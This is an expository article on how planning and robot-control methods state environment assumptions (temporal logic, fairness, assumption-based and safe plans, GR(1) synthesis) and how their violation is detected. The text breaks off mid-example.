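# Explicit environment assumptions in planning and robot control, and how their violation is detected

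## Plans, environment models and conditional guarantees

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance which actions will bring an agent to a goal. Controller synthesis, a neighbouring field, produces programs that keep reacting to a robot's sensors while maintaining a set of requirements. A planner can return a plan with a proof that it reaches the goal, and a synthesis tool can return a controller that is correct by construction. Both guarantees apply to a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings. If a door is open in the description but locked in the building, the proof is still valid even though the robot cannot get through the door.

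Researchers in planning and robot control write down part of an agent's dependence on its environment as an environment assumption A, a condition on how the environment behaves over time. They then prove that the agent achieves some guarantee S as long as A holds, a claim of the form A → S ("if A, then S"). The environment here is everything the agent does not control, including other agents and the uncertain outcomes of its own actions. A reader can judge whether a written assumption is plausible, and a program can compare it with what the robot observes. How useful these checks are depends on the logic of the claim and on which assumptions are left unwritten.

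### A plan is correct in a model

*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) gives an example with four regions: Assembly, Loading, Aisle and Walkway. A robot in Assembly must get to Loading without ever sharing a region with an obstacle, which is in the Walkway. The robot has one skill, move_1, which takes it from Assembly through the Aisle to Loading. The user supplies the assumption that the obstacle does not move. Under this assumption, the plan is simply to run move_1.

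Proving that a plan works requires a model of what actions do. In *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) use a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from performing action a in state s. A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It solves a planning problem if applying γ to the actions in turn, from the initial state, ends in a goal state. Anyone can check this by calculation from the model, without observing the world.

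Under γ, anything an action does not explicitly change keeps its value. Since move_1 has no listed effect on the obstacle, γ leaves the obstacle in the Walkway. The classical model therefore contains the static-obstacle assumption without anyone having to write it.

Ghallab and colleagues warn that such a model may be imperfect, and their simplest procedure for executing a plan partly allows for this. Before each action, it observes the current state and stops with a failure if the next action is not applicable. This check can miss relevant changes. The only precondition of move_1 is that the robot is in Assembly, so if somebody pushes the obstacle into the Aisle before the robot leaves, move_1 is still applicable and the robot drives in.

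*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a program and its specification are both descriptions framed in terms of some model, and that a correctness proof establishes that the two descriptions agree. No step of the proof concerns whether the model fits the world. Smith wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call this agreement "relative consistency". His example is a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large contingent of Soviet missiles was on its way to the United States. The designers had not foreseen that the rising moon would reflect the station's radar signals. Nobody had proved the system correct, but on Smith's account a proof would have given no reason to expect anyone to notice this omission.

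He doubted that more careful specification could close the gap. Even an order for a refrigerator rests on conditions that nobody writes into the contract, such as that the customer will not run it upside down or put a working toaster inside. But he accepted that acting provides feedback, because a system with adequate sensors can find out from what happens that its model was wrong. Environment assumptions make use of that feedback by stating a previously unstated condition in a form that a program can test against observations.

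### Traces and temporal logic

That form is usually linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of a trace, the sequence of states in one execution. In the version that Meng and Kress-Gazit use, a trace is an infinite sequence σ₀σ₁σ₂…, where each σᵢ is the set of basic facts, such as "robot in Assembly", that are true at step i. Real executions end, so Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a finished run as infinite by repeating its last state forever.

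Besides the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), LTL has these temporal operators:

- Next: ○φ is true at a step if φ is true at the following step, as in ○(robot in Aisle).
- Eventually: ◇φ is true if φ is true now or at some later step, as in ◇(robot in Loading).
- Always: □φ is true if φ is true now and at every later step, as in □¬(robot in Walkway).
- Until: φ U ψ is true if ψ is true now or later and φ is true at every step before that, as in (robot in Assembly) U (robot in Aisle).

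A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. Only ○ and U are basic, since ◇φ abbreviates "true U φ" and □φ abbreviates ¬◇¬φ. The formula □◇φ is true if φ is true infinitely often, and ◇□φ is true if φ becomes true at some point and stays true.

Alpern and Schneider formally defined the distinction between safety and liveness properties of traces. If a trace violates a safety property, some finite prefix of it cannot be extended to a trace that satisfies the property. The formula □¬(robot in Aisle ∧ obstacle in Aisle) expresses a safety property, because if the robot and an obstacle are both in Aisle at step 7, nothing that happens later can make the formula true. A liveness property is one that every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy. The formula ◇(robot in Loading) expresses a liveness property, since a robot that has been in Assembly for a year may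 still reach Loading.

Some properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. The "until" formula in the list above fails at a definite moment if the robot goes to the Walkway first, but at no particular moment if the robot never leaves Assembly. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every trace except those in P̄ but not in P. Then P is the intersection of P̄ and L. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If one had none, all its continuations would lie in P̄ but outside P, and removing them from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property containing P, which is impossible.

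A monitor is a program that reads the execution step by step and reports violations. It can detect the failure of a safety assumption from a finite record, but not the failure of a liveness assumption.

### What the implication excludes

For the robot and the obstacle, the assumption and the guarantee are:

A = (obstacle in Walkway) ∧ □(obstacle in Walkway → ○ obstacle in Walkway)

S = ◇(robot in Loading) ∧ □¬(robot and obstacle in the same region)

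The second half of A is the static-obstacle assumption as Meng and Kress-Gazit write it, and the first half records where the obstacle starts. Both are necessary. The second half alone is also true of a trace in which the obstacle starts in the Aisle and never enters the Walkway. Together they place the obstacle in the Walkway at every step. A is a safety property, and a single move out of the Walkway refutes it. S joins a liveness property to a safety property. (In GR(1) specifications, the restricted form of A → S from which tools usually compute robot controllers, the goal would be a recurring one, □◇(robot in Loading).)

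The arrow is the ordinary implication of logic, so A → S is false in one case only:

| A | S | A → S | A run of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | The obstacle stays in the Walkway and the robot reaches Loading through the Aisle. |
| true | false | false | The obstacle stays in the Walkway and the robot never arrives, or drives into the Walkway. |
| false | true | true | The obstacle moves into the Aisle after the robot has reached Loading. |
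| false | false | true | The obstacle moves into the Aisle while the robot is in Assembly, and the robot drives into the Aisle. |

Proving that a controller satisfies A → S means proving that none of its runs falls in the second row. In the last two rows A fails, so the implication is true whatever the robot does. Once the obstacle has left the Walkway, the robot satisfies A → S whether it parks in Assembly for good, finds a safe way round, or drives into the obstacle. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it is permanent. Because A is a safety property, nothing the obstacle does later can make A true of that trace again, so the proof gives no guarantee for the rest of the run.

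The order in which A and S fail does not matter either. If the robot drives into the Walkway at step 1 and a worker moves the obstacle at step 5, both A and S are false of the trace as a whole, so A → S is true. A controller cannot count on a worker doing this, so it could exploit the implication only if it could make the obstacle move.

The scenario that Meng and Kress-Gazit set out to repair begins like the fourth row, with the obstacle moving to the Aisle while the robot is executing move_1 but still in Assembly. They say only that the robot's behaviour is then no longer guaranteed, not that the task must fail. A user who reads "provably correct" without reading A cannot tell these cases apart.

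### Assumptions inside ordinary planning guarantees

One might think that a guarantee with no A in front of it is unconditional. In planning it is not, because the description of the actions is itself an assumption. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, show how to write a whole planning domain as one LTL formula:

init ∧ (□δ ∨ (δ U ¬pre))

Here init describes the possible initial states, pre is true when the preconditions of the agent's current action hold, and δ is true at a step if the next state is among the listed results of that action. So the world starts as described, and actions have only their listed results, either forever or until the agent tries an action whose preconditions are false. The second alternative is needed because no environment can force the agent to respect preconditions. Once the agent has tried such an action,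 the formula does not constrain what happens next. Meng and Kress-Gazit do something similar on a smaller scale when they include the effects of move_1 in the environment's assumptions, alongside the assumption about the obstacle.

Planning involves a subtler assumption when an action has several possible results. Planners often list these results without probabilities because, as Nau (2025) points out in *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, the probabilities may be unavailable, or one may want a plan that works for every outcome. The plan then becomes a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that move_1 either takes it from Assembly into the Aisle or leaves it in Assembly. The natural policy is to repeat move_1 until the robot reaches the Aisle.

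*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) sets out the two standard guarantees for such policies in fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning. A strong solution reaches the goal on every trajectory the policy can produce. A strong cyclic solution guarantees only that the policy can still reach the goal from every state it can reach. Retrying move_1 is strong cyclic because the next attempt can always succeed, but it is not strong because the model allows every attempt to slip. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) describes the strong cyclic guarantee in terms of termination: an execution can always terminate, and if it does, it has achieved the goal.

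A plan that can terminate may still run forever. *Generalized Planning with Loops under Strong Fairness Constraints*, by De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardina, illustrates this with two slot machines. One is mechanical and fair, and the other is electronic and may have a bug that permits an endless losing streak. Both have the same description in the planning domain, in which each play leads to a win or a loss, so losing forever is a legitimate run of the model for either machine. Yet a player who keeps playing will eventually win on the first machine, while no plan guarantees a win on the second. The domain omits the condition that distinguishes them, □◇play → □◇win, which means that if the player plays infinitely often, wins occur infinitely often.

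The general condition is fairness. If the agent tries an action in the same state infinitely often, each of its possible outcomes must follow infinitely often. Aminof and colleagues write it as a conjunction over every state s and every action a available in s:

□◇(s ∧ a) → ⋀ □◇(s ∧ a ∧ ○s′), with one conjunct on the right for each possible successor s′

For the slipping robot, the relevant conjunct is □◇(robot in Assembly ∧ move_1) → □◇(robot in Assembly ∧ move_1 ∧ ○ robot in Aisle). Rodriguez and colleagues prove that a policy is strong cyclic exactly when every fair trajectory reaches the goal. An infinite trajectory through finitely many states must visit some state infinitely often. If the trajectory is fair, it also visits each possible successor of that state infinitely often. By the same reasoning, it visits every state the policy can reach from there. Under a strong cyclic policy,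 those states include a goal state. Conversely, if the policy can reach a state from which it has no path to the goal, some fair trajectory passes through that state and never reaches the goal.

A strong cyclic guarantee has the form A → S, with fairness as part of A, so a planner that reports "solution found" has left out A. In *Fair LTL Synthesis for Non-Deterministic Systems Using Strong Cyclic Planners*, Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner note that in synthesis, by contrast, the user typically states fairness in the input. Rodriguez and colleagues object that assumptions built into a solver, as fairness is in strong cyclic planning, cannot be combined, so a user cannot declare that wheel slip is fair while a rival robot's moves are not. Fairness also does not suit every effect. In another example from De Giacomo and colleagues, endless chopping must eventually bring a tree down, but requiring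 it also to leave the tree standing infinitely often would be a mistake, because a felled tree stays felled.

Stating the fairness assumption makes clear what the guarantee depends on, but no monitor can detect a violation from a finite run, because fairness is a liveness property. However many times the wheels have slipped, the environment could still cycle through all the outcomes from the next attempt on, and the complete trace would be fair. A robot with a jammed brake can therefore fail ten thousand times without violating the assumption. If each attempt succeeds independently with some fixed probability above zero, an endless run of failures has probability zero, which is why fairness is a reasonable assumption for dice and coins, but with a jammed brake the probability of success is zero. A monitor can detect a violation of a bounded assumption, such as that move_1 succeeds within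 five consecutive attempts. This is a safety property, and a fifth failure in a row refutes it. It is also a stronger assumption than fairness, and chance alone will sometimes violate it.

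## Planning on assumptions when the agent cannot see everything

A monitor that reads every state of an execution can catch any violation of a safety assumption. Most robots, however, sense only a small part of their environment, and an assumption may fail in a part they cannot sense. The robot then continues with a plan whose proof no longer applies, without observing the failure.

Planning researchers use the term partial observability for cases where the agent cannot see everything relevant to its task. Assumptions are attractive in these cases because planning for everything the agent cannot see takes a lot of computation. They are also riskier, because the agent may never find out that one was false.

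### Belief states and what they cost

Suppose a robot stands in an office, holding a package that it must leave in the corridor. The door between the two rooms is either open or shut and never changes, and the robot cannot sense it directly. The robot has three actions. *Go* takes it into the corridor if the door is open and leaves it in the office if the door is shut. *Drop* puts the package on the floor of the room the robot is in, and the robot cannot pick it up again. *Look* reveals which room the robot is in, and is the only action that produces an observation.

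A state lists where the robot is, how the door stands and where the package is. Since the robot does not know which state it is in, the planner works with a belief state, the set of states the world may be in, given what the agent has done and observed. At the start this is:

B₀ = {(office, open, held), (office, shut, held)}

To find the belief state after an action, the planner applies the action to every member. After *go* it is:

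B₁ = {(corridor, open, held), (office, shut, held)}

An observation removes the possible states that are inconsistent with it. If the robot now sees the corridor, only (corridor, open, held) remains. If it sees the office, only (office, shut, held) remains.

A plan can therefore be a tree, with a branch for each thing the robot might see. Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues (2006), in *Strong Planning under Partial Observability*, extend the strong guarantee to such trees, which must also succeed from every possible initial state. The office problem has no strong plan because the robot can find out that the door is shut but has no action that opens it.

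Even when a strong plan exists, it may be hard to find. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty belief states. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 states, and the number of belief states over those has 309 digits. A planner will reach only a tiny fraction of them, but it must solve every branch that an observation could open, including the improbable ones. Some researchers have concluded that agents should plan during execution, because complete plans are often too large to generate beforehand. Muise, Belle and McIlraith (2020), in *Computing Contingent Plans via Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning*, respond with a technique that does generate them beforehand. Better algorithms can thus reduce some of the computation, but they do not help with a problem like the office, where no plan covers every case.

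### Robots that assume and replan

Some early mobile robots made planning easier by considering only one case. *Assumptive Planning and Execution* (Nourbakhsh and Genesereth, 1996) describes the architecture with which Dervish, a Stanford University robot, won a national robot competition in 1994. Dervish kept a weighted set of places where it might be and planned one route, assuming it was in the most likely one. It updated the set each time its sonars detected a feature, and planned again if the most likely place was no longer on the route.

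Dervish had 4 possible actions and 15 possible percepts, so planning ten steps ahead on one assumption meant searching at most 4¹⁰ states, or about a million. A planner that prepared for every percept would have faced 60¹⁰ states, or about 6 × 10¹⁷.

Nourbakhsh and Genesereth accept that assumptions can be "tragically wrong" and set two requirements. The robot must not treat an unsolved problem as solved, and it must not take a step that makes the problem unsolvable. In the office, a robot that assumes the door is open and executes *go*, *drop* violates both if the door is shut. It counts the package as delivered, but the package lies on the office floor, where the robot cannot retrieve it. Their algorithm takes only steps that keep the goal reachable, so a wrong assumption delays the robot but does not prevent it from reaching the goal.

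Under the widely used freespace assumption, a robot crossing unknown terrain treats every place it has not yet seen as passable and follows the shortest path on that basis. When its sensors detect an obstacle on the path, it adds the obstacle to its map and computes a new path. *D\* Lite*, the algorithm in *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, computes the new path efficiently.

This optimism is safe if the robot can always drive back the way it came, because it will notice any obstacle that blocks its path and no detour can trap it. Each new plan follows the discovery of at least one new obstacle, so on a finite map the robot must eventually reach the goal or learn that no route exists, though it may travel a long way first. *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* (1997) shows that the method has good performance guarantees on some maps, such as grids, but is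 not worst-case optimal in general.

Replanning does not require an assumption. The algorithm in *Interleaving Execution and Planning for Nondeterministic, Partially Observable Domains* (Bertoli, Cimatti and Traverso, 2004) alternates between planning and execution and always terminates, either at the goal or with the finding that progress towards it is no longer guaranteed. For a robot behind a shut door, that finding is the best available outcome. An assumption adds a reason to leave parts of the search undone.

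### Pruning the search with an assumption

If the planner may assume that the door is open, B₀ shrinks to {(office, open, held)}. Every later belief state then also has one member, and the planner can predict every observation, so the tree becomes a sequence. In a larger problem, the number of initial states halves with each independent yes-or-no fact whose value the planner assumes.

Albore and Bertoli (2004), in *Generating Safe Assumption-Based Plans for Partially Observable, Nondeterministic Domains*, used what they call a simple assumption language. Albore and Bertoli (2006), in *Safe LTL Assumption-Based Planning*, moved to linear temporal logic (LTL), which lets a user describe how the environment normally behaves over time as well as what is true of it. Their planner searches forward from the initial belief state and builds conditional plans. The search is symbolic, meaning it represents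 a set of states as one logical expression and operates on the whole set at once.

A temporal assumption complicates the search, because whether a state is admissible may depend on how the agent got there. The planner has to record, for each possible state, what the assumption still requires. One standard technique for this, formula progression, splits a formula into a part about the present and a part about the next step. For "until", the split is:

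φ U ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ U ψ))

Change the office example so that the door may swing open or shut at any step, and let the assumption be (door open) U (robot in corridor). In (office, shut, held) the robot is not in the corridor and the door is not open, so both halves of the split are false and the planner discards the state. In (office, open, held) the door is open, so the state survives and the same formula applies to its successors. After *go*, the robot is in the corridor and the door behind it may have swung either way:

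{(corridor, open, held), (corridor, shut, held)}

The right-hand side of the "until" is now true in both states, so the assumption requires nothing more and the planner keeps both. Under the stronger assumption □(door open), the planner would also have discarded (corridor, shut, held). It would then have one fewer state to track, but the plan's guarantee would no longer hold whenever the door closed behind the robot, even though that does not affect the delivery.

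Only the safety part of an assumption lets progression prune a step-by-step search. Progression never reduces a liveness assumption such as □◇(door open) to "false", so such an assumption never rules out a state during the search.

### Safe plans

While the robot executes the plan, a monitor can track a belief state of its own that does not rely on the assumption. For the original office, with a door that stays as it is, the plan *go*, *drop* produces these two records:

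| | Planner, assuming the door is open | Monitor, assuming nothing about the door |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {(office, open, held)} | {(office, open, held), (office, shut, held)} |
| After *go* | {(corridor, open, held)} | {(corridor, open, held), (office, shut, held)} |
| After *drop* | {(corridor, open, on corridor floor)} | {(corridor, open, on corridor floor), (office, shut, on office floor)} |

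The plan is correct if the door is open, as assumed. If the door is shut, the robot never leaves the office, but it receives no observations in either case. The monitor's final belief state therefore includes both success and failure, with no way to tell which occurred. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever failure is possible, the robot will replan even when the door is open, but if it raises one only when failure is certain, the robot will leave the package in the office when the door is shut.

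Albore and Bertoli's response is to put the burden on the plan. Under their 2004 definition, an assumption-based plan is safe if it succeeds whenever the assumption holds and if, in addition, a suitable monitor can trace every assumption failure that endangers its success. In terms of observations, a run on which the plan would fail must not look the same as a run on which the assumption holds. The plan *go*, *drop* does not meet this condition. The plan *go*, *look*, *drop* does, because *look* splits the monitor's belief state in two:

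- If the robot sees the corridor, the monitor is left with {(corridor, open, held)}, and *drop* achieves the goal.
- If it sees the office, the monitor is left with {(office, shut, held)}. The assumption has failed, and the robot replans with the package still in its grip.

The planner only has to ensure that the robot will recognise the second case, not work out what to do in it. This is why a safe plan exists for the office but a strong plan does not.

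The robot has to look before it drops the package. The plan *go*, *drop*, *look* would also expose the failure, but only once the package was on the office floor and replanning could no longer help. Detection is useful only before the first action that the robot cannot undo, which is why Nourbakhsh and Genesereth require that the goal stay reachable.

The monitor does not need to detect every assumption failure. Suppose the office has another door, to a storeroom, and the user's assumption states that both doors are open. After the agent performs *go* and *look* and sees the corridor, the monitor still cannot tell whether the storeroom door is open, so it cannot tell whether the assumption is true. But *drop* achieves the goal whether or not that door is open. The 2004 definition counts the plan *go*, *look*, *drop* as safe because it concerns only failures that threaten success.

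Under Albore and Bertoli's 2006 definition, a plan is safe if, during its execution, the monitor can always tell whether the environment's behaviour is one of those planned for. This makes more sense if a behaviour counts as planned for whenever the plan still leads to the goal. On that reading, the definition agrees with the earlier one about the storeroom, but it also explicitly requires the monitor to recognise harmless runs as well as dangerous ones. If "planned for" instead meant "consistent with the assumption", the condition would be stricter than the earlier one. The robot would have to inspect the storeroom door merely so that the monitor could tell whether the assumption held, and a shut door would trigger replanning even though the plan still worked. That fits poorly with the condition's stated purpose of ruling out useless replanning.

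In the 2004 paper's experiments, safe plans kept replanning to a minimum while the planner remained efficient. In the 2006 paper's experiments, LTL assumptions greatly sped up plan generation, and requiring safety prevented time-consuming replanning without slowing the planner significantly. The safety result is more informative than the speedup, because one might expect the extra observations to take up much of the time the assumptions had saved.

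The observations still cost something during execution. Boutilier (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, treats each check as a decision that weighs its cost against the value of the information, which depends on how good the best alternative plan is at that point. Let q be the probability that the door is shut and c the cost of looking. Let V be the value of the best alternative if the robot discovers the shut door while still holding the package, and W the value of a package left in the office. Looking is worthwhile if

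q(V − W) > c

If V − W is 100 and c is 1, the robot should look when the door is shut one time in fifty, but not when it is shut one time in a thousand. A safe plan includes the look in both cases. The calculation requires estimates of these probabilities and gives the better average result if they are right, but a robot that follows it will occasionally misdeliver a package without anyone being told. Boutilier also notes that a failed precondition may become true again without the robot doing anything. A robot that replans as soon as it learns that a distant door is shut may abandon a route that would have been open by the time it arrived.

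### When the planner chooses the assumptions

So far, a person has supplied the assumption. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Davis-Mendelow, Baier and McIlraith, 2013) has the planner produce it along with the plan. In the paper's example, someone is going home from work but does not know whether the subway is running and cannot find out. Walking is the only plan that works in every case, but most people would assume that the subway is running and take it.

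The planner's input includes a set U of facts that it may assume. It returns a pair (ρ, α), where α is a sequence of actions and ρ lists one assumption for each state the actions pass through. The pair is a solution if every execution of α that agrees with ρ runs to its end and reaches the goal, and at least one such execution exists. For the trip home, the planner returns "walk to station A, take the subway to station B, walk home" and assumes only that the subway is running at the moment of boarding.

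Without the second condition, the planner could assume something impossible. No execution would then agree with ρ, so any sequence of actions would count as a plan. This is vacuous satisfaction again, caused here by the planner's choice of A. The condition excludes only impossible assumptions, so the planner can still make improbable ones. If U contains every fact, the planner may even assume that the goal is already achieved.

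Davis-Mendelow and colleagues deal with this in two ways. Their planner A0 excludes facts mentioned in the goal from U unless the user specifies U. They also treat each assumption as an action with a cost, so a user can give reasonable assumptions low costs and far-fetched ones high costs. The number of assumptions in a plan thus depends on these costs as well as on the problem. On one problem about collecting coins in a building, when an assumption cost ten times as much as an ordinary action, the planner made no assumptions and returned a plan of length 31. When an assumption cost only twice as much, the planner made five assumptions and the plan's length fell to 8.

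The planner also needs a way to avoid unnecessary assumptions. The simplest way to plan on assumptions is to guess the complete initial state and then plan as if it were known. In one delivery problem, this naive method made 92 assumptions, while A0 made 2. But the naive method was sometimes much faster. On one lock-and-key puzzle it took 0.04 seconds, while A0 took 36.68 seconds because it had to work out how the unknown facts depend on one another.

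The assumptions the user allows also determine how hard planning is in theory. If the planner may assume none of the facts that the description leaves uncertain, it must find a plan that works from every possible initial state without sensors. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. If the planner may assume all of those facts, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, like planning with a fully known initial state.

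The resulting plans are not safe in Albore and Bertoli's sense. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues designed the method for agents that cannot sense anything at run time, so their definition does not require a failure to be noticeable. In the office example, the plan *go*, *drop* with the assumption "the door is open" is a complete solution.

Calvo and Baier, in *Assumption-Based Planning with Sensing via Contingent Planning*, extend the method to agents that can observe. Each step of the plan tree now carries an assumption h as well as an action, and h acts as a filter on the belief state S:

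Filter(S, h) = the states in S in which h is true

The action must be executable in every state that passes the filter, and at least one state must pass. Calvo and Baier require the second condition because every action is trivially executable in an empty belief state, so a planner could otherwise fill its plans with spurious steps. In their version of the commute, the traveller walks to the station and checks whether the subway is operating. If it is not, the traveller takes the bus, assuming that the drivers are not on strike, which no action can check.

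In this example the planner assumes only what the traveller cannot observe, but the definition also allows assumptions about things the agent could check. In another of Calvo and Baier's test problems, patients may be allergic to a medicine. The plan can include allergy tests, and an alternative medicine can be imported, but the planner may also simply assume that the patient is not allergic. On the largest of these problems, a planner without assumptions returned a plan of length 620, while one version of Calvo and Baier's planner returned a plan of length 53 that made five assumptions. Much of the saving in such cases comes from leaving out the tests that would have shown whether an assumption was true.

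### What to tell the user about chosen assumptions

Calvo and Baier point out that a planner may assume a fact just because it needs it, however unlikely the fact is. They suggest that a human expert can judge afterwards whether the assumptions were reasonable, but the actions alone do not reveal what the planner assumed. *Planning with Incomplete Information in Quantified Answer Set Programming* (2021) describes a small room-sweeping problem with two solutions. One consists of the single action *sweep* and assumes that room 2 is occupied. The other has a different plan and assumes that room 1 is occupied. Someone who receives only the instruction to sweep cannot tell which room to check.

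The wording of an assumption affects whether anyone can judge it. The general definition of Davis-Mendelow and colleagues lets a planner for the office assume that the robot is in the corridor after *go*, because this is true on some execution. But that amounts to assuming that the plan works. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues prove that, if every fact is assumable, any plan with assumptions about later states also has a version whose only assumption concerns the initial state. The proof works backwards through the actions, deriving what must have been true before each one. For *go* to end in the corridor, the door must have been open, which a user can check by walking over to it.

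The reverse calculation moves an initial assumption forward to the step that first depends on it. The robot then knows when the assumption has to be true, and that step is the natural place to monitor it. For example, if the subway only has to be running when the user boards, a breakdown at breakfast may not matter.

An assumption can also be something for the user to bring about. In Pellier and Fiorino's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2018), which shares its title with the work of Davis-Mendelow and colleagues, a planner may assume something it knows to be false. For example, an agent without fuel announces that it could take a passenger to the park if it had some. Another agent then offers fuel, and the assumption disappears from the plan. The original plan is useful only if the planner marks the missing fuel as a request, because a user who reads the plan as a prediction will find it wrong.

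The user also needs to know whether the robot would notice if the assumption were false. Two plans for the office may both state that the door is open, but only one has the robot look before the drop. A user who doubts the assumption can run that plan and wait for an alarm. Under the other plan, the user has to check the door before the robot sets off, because a failed delivery will look exactly like a successful one.

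## Computing a robot controller from assumptions and guarantees

A plan such as *go*, *look*, *drop* ends once the robot has delivered its package. A robot that carries parts between Assembly and Loading all day needs a controller, a finite-state machine that reads the sensors at every step and chooses the next move for as long as the system runs. Synthesis tools take a specification A → S and either compute a controller that satisfies it or establish that none exists. The synthesis methods discussed here assume that the sensors correctly report every fact the specification mentions, although real sensors make mistakes. These methods deal with uncertainty about what the environment will do next, which the assumptions must limit enough for the robot to succeed.

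### The GR(1) form

Deciding whether a controller exists for an unrestricted LTL specification is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time is an exponential of an exponential of the formula's length. This result gave synthesis a reputation for being hopelessly intractable, according to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011). The paper describes a restricted class of specifications, generalized reactivity of rank 1 or GR(1), for which the problem is much easier. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009), Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas used GR(1) specifications to compute controllers for mobile robots.

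A GR(1) specification divides the yes-or-no variables into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the robot sets. "Obstacle in Aisle" is an input, while "robot in Assembly" and "camera on" are outputs. Both A and S are conjunctions of initial, safety and recurring conditions. In each condition, B stands for a formula with no temporal operators other than the "next" shown in the table:

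| Condition | Form | What B may mention in A | What B may mention in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | B | inputs | inputs and outputs |
| Safety | □B | current inputs and outputs, next inputs | current inputs and outputs, next inputs, next outputs |
| Recurring | □◇B | current inputs and outputs | current inputs and outputs |

The environment moves first at each step, so a safety assumption cannot mention the robot's next outputs, which the robot has not yet chosen. The robot moves second, so its safety guarantees may refer to the input that has just arrived. Details vary by tool. For example, the synthesizer *slugs*, which *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) uses for robot supervisors, also allows next values in recurring conditions.

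The static-obstacle assumption, □(obstacle in Walkway → ○ obstacle in Walkway), fits the form, and so does the ban on sharing a region with an obstacle. The formula ◇□(robot in Loading), which requires the robot to eventually reach Loading and stay there, does not. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that this form could express most of the specifications they encountered, either directly or after translation. Translation often adds variables. For example, "every request is eventually granted" needs a variable that records whether a request is outstanding.

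### Synthesis as a game

The synthesis algorithm treats the specification as a game between the robot and the environment. A state of the game assigns a value to every variable. At each step, the environment chooses the next inputs from those its safety assumptions allow. The robot sees them and chooses the next outputs from those its safety guarantees allow. A player with no legal move loses. If play continues forever, the robot wins when every recurring guarantee is true infinitely often or some recurring assumption is true only finitely often.

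The specification is realizable if, for every initial input that A allows, the robot can choose initial outputs from which it can always win. The robot's winning strategy, written as a finite-state machine, is the controller. If the specification is unrealizable, the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of playing that defeats every controller.

To find the winning states, the algorithm repeatedly applies one operation to sets of states. For a set T, let Pre(T) contain every state from which the robot can be in T after one step, whatever legal input the environment chooses. Let a₁, …, aₘ be the conditions inside the recurring assumptions and g₁, …, gₙ those inside the recurring guarantees. In the compact notation of *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024), the set of winning states is a triple fixpoint:

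W = νZ. ⋀ⱼ μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [(gⱼ ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X))]

The symbol μ means "start with the empty set and recompute until nothing changes", so the set grows. The symbol ν means "start with all states and recompute until nothing changes", so the set shrinks. Each layer has its own task:

- **X** finds places where the robot can afford to wait. It contains states where some aᵢ is false and the robot can keep the play in such states until it can make progress towards gⱼ. If the play stays there forever, aᵢ is true only finitely often and the assumption has failed.
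- **Y** grows outwards from the states where gⱼ is true. Each round adds the states from which the robot can force the play into an earlier round, together with the waiting states that X finds. From any state in Y, the robot therefore reaches gⱼ unless an assumption fails.
- **Z** keeps only states from which this works for every guarantee, and requires the robot to be able to return to such a state after reaching each gⱼ. The robot can then pursue the guarantees in turn, forever.

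Bloem and colleagues extract the controller from the intermediate sets. The controller stores which guarantee is current. It moves into the set Y from an earlier round whenever it can, and otherwise stays in X. Once it reaches the current guarantee, it switches to the next one.

With N states, the algorithm applies Pre at most on the order of nmN² times. A naive implementation of the three nested loops is cubic in N. The algorithm avoids this by starting each computation of X from an earlier result, as the pseudocode in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) shows. N doubles with every added variable, so GR(1) synthesis is still exponential in the number of variables, but not doubly exponential like full LTL synthesis.

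In practice the algorithm is often fast because it operates on whole sets of states at once. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) gives a specification for a small robot that carries cargo between stations. One version had 23 yes-or-no variables, 12 of them added by the translation into GR(1), giving about 8.4 million states. A laptop checked realizability in 0.2 seconds and built a controller with 3,412 states in another 1.8 seconds.

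### A game with one route

Suppose the Walkway is closed to the robot, though the obstacle may still stand there. The only route between Assembly and Loading is then through the Aisle. At each step the robot either stays where it is or moves to an adjoining region. The only input is whether the Aisle is blocked (the obstacle is in it) or clear. The robot must never be in the Aisle while it is blocked, and must satisfy two recurring guarantees, □◇(robot in Assembly) and □◇(robot in Loading).

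The rules leave five legal states: Assembly/clear, Assembly/blocked, Aisle/clear, Loading/clear and Loading/blocked. If the obstacle enters the Aisle while the robot is there, the robot detects it and leaves within the same step, so the obstacle cannot force a collision in this model.

Suppose the robot starts in Assembly and the specification includes no assumption about the obstacle. The obstacle can then move into the Aisle at the first step and stay there. The robot must enter the Aisle to reach Loading, but doing so would violate its safety guarantee. No controller can satisfy the specification, so it is unrealizable, and the obstacle's behavior is a counterstrategy.

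Now add the assumption □◇(Aisle clear). The algorithm computes Y for the goal "robot in Loading" as follows, starting with Z as the set of all five states:

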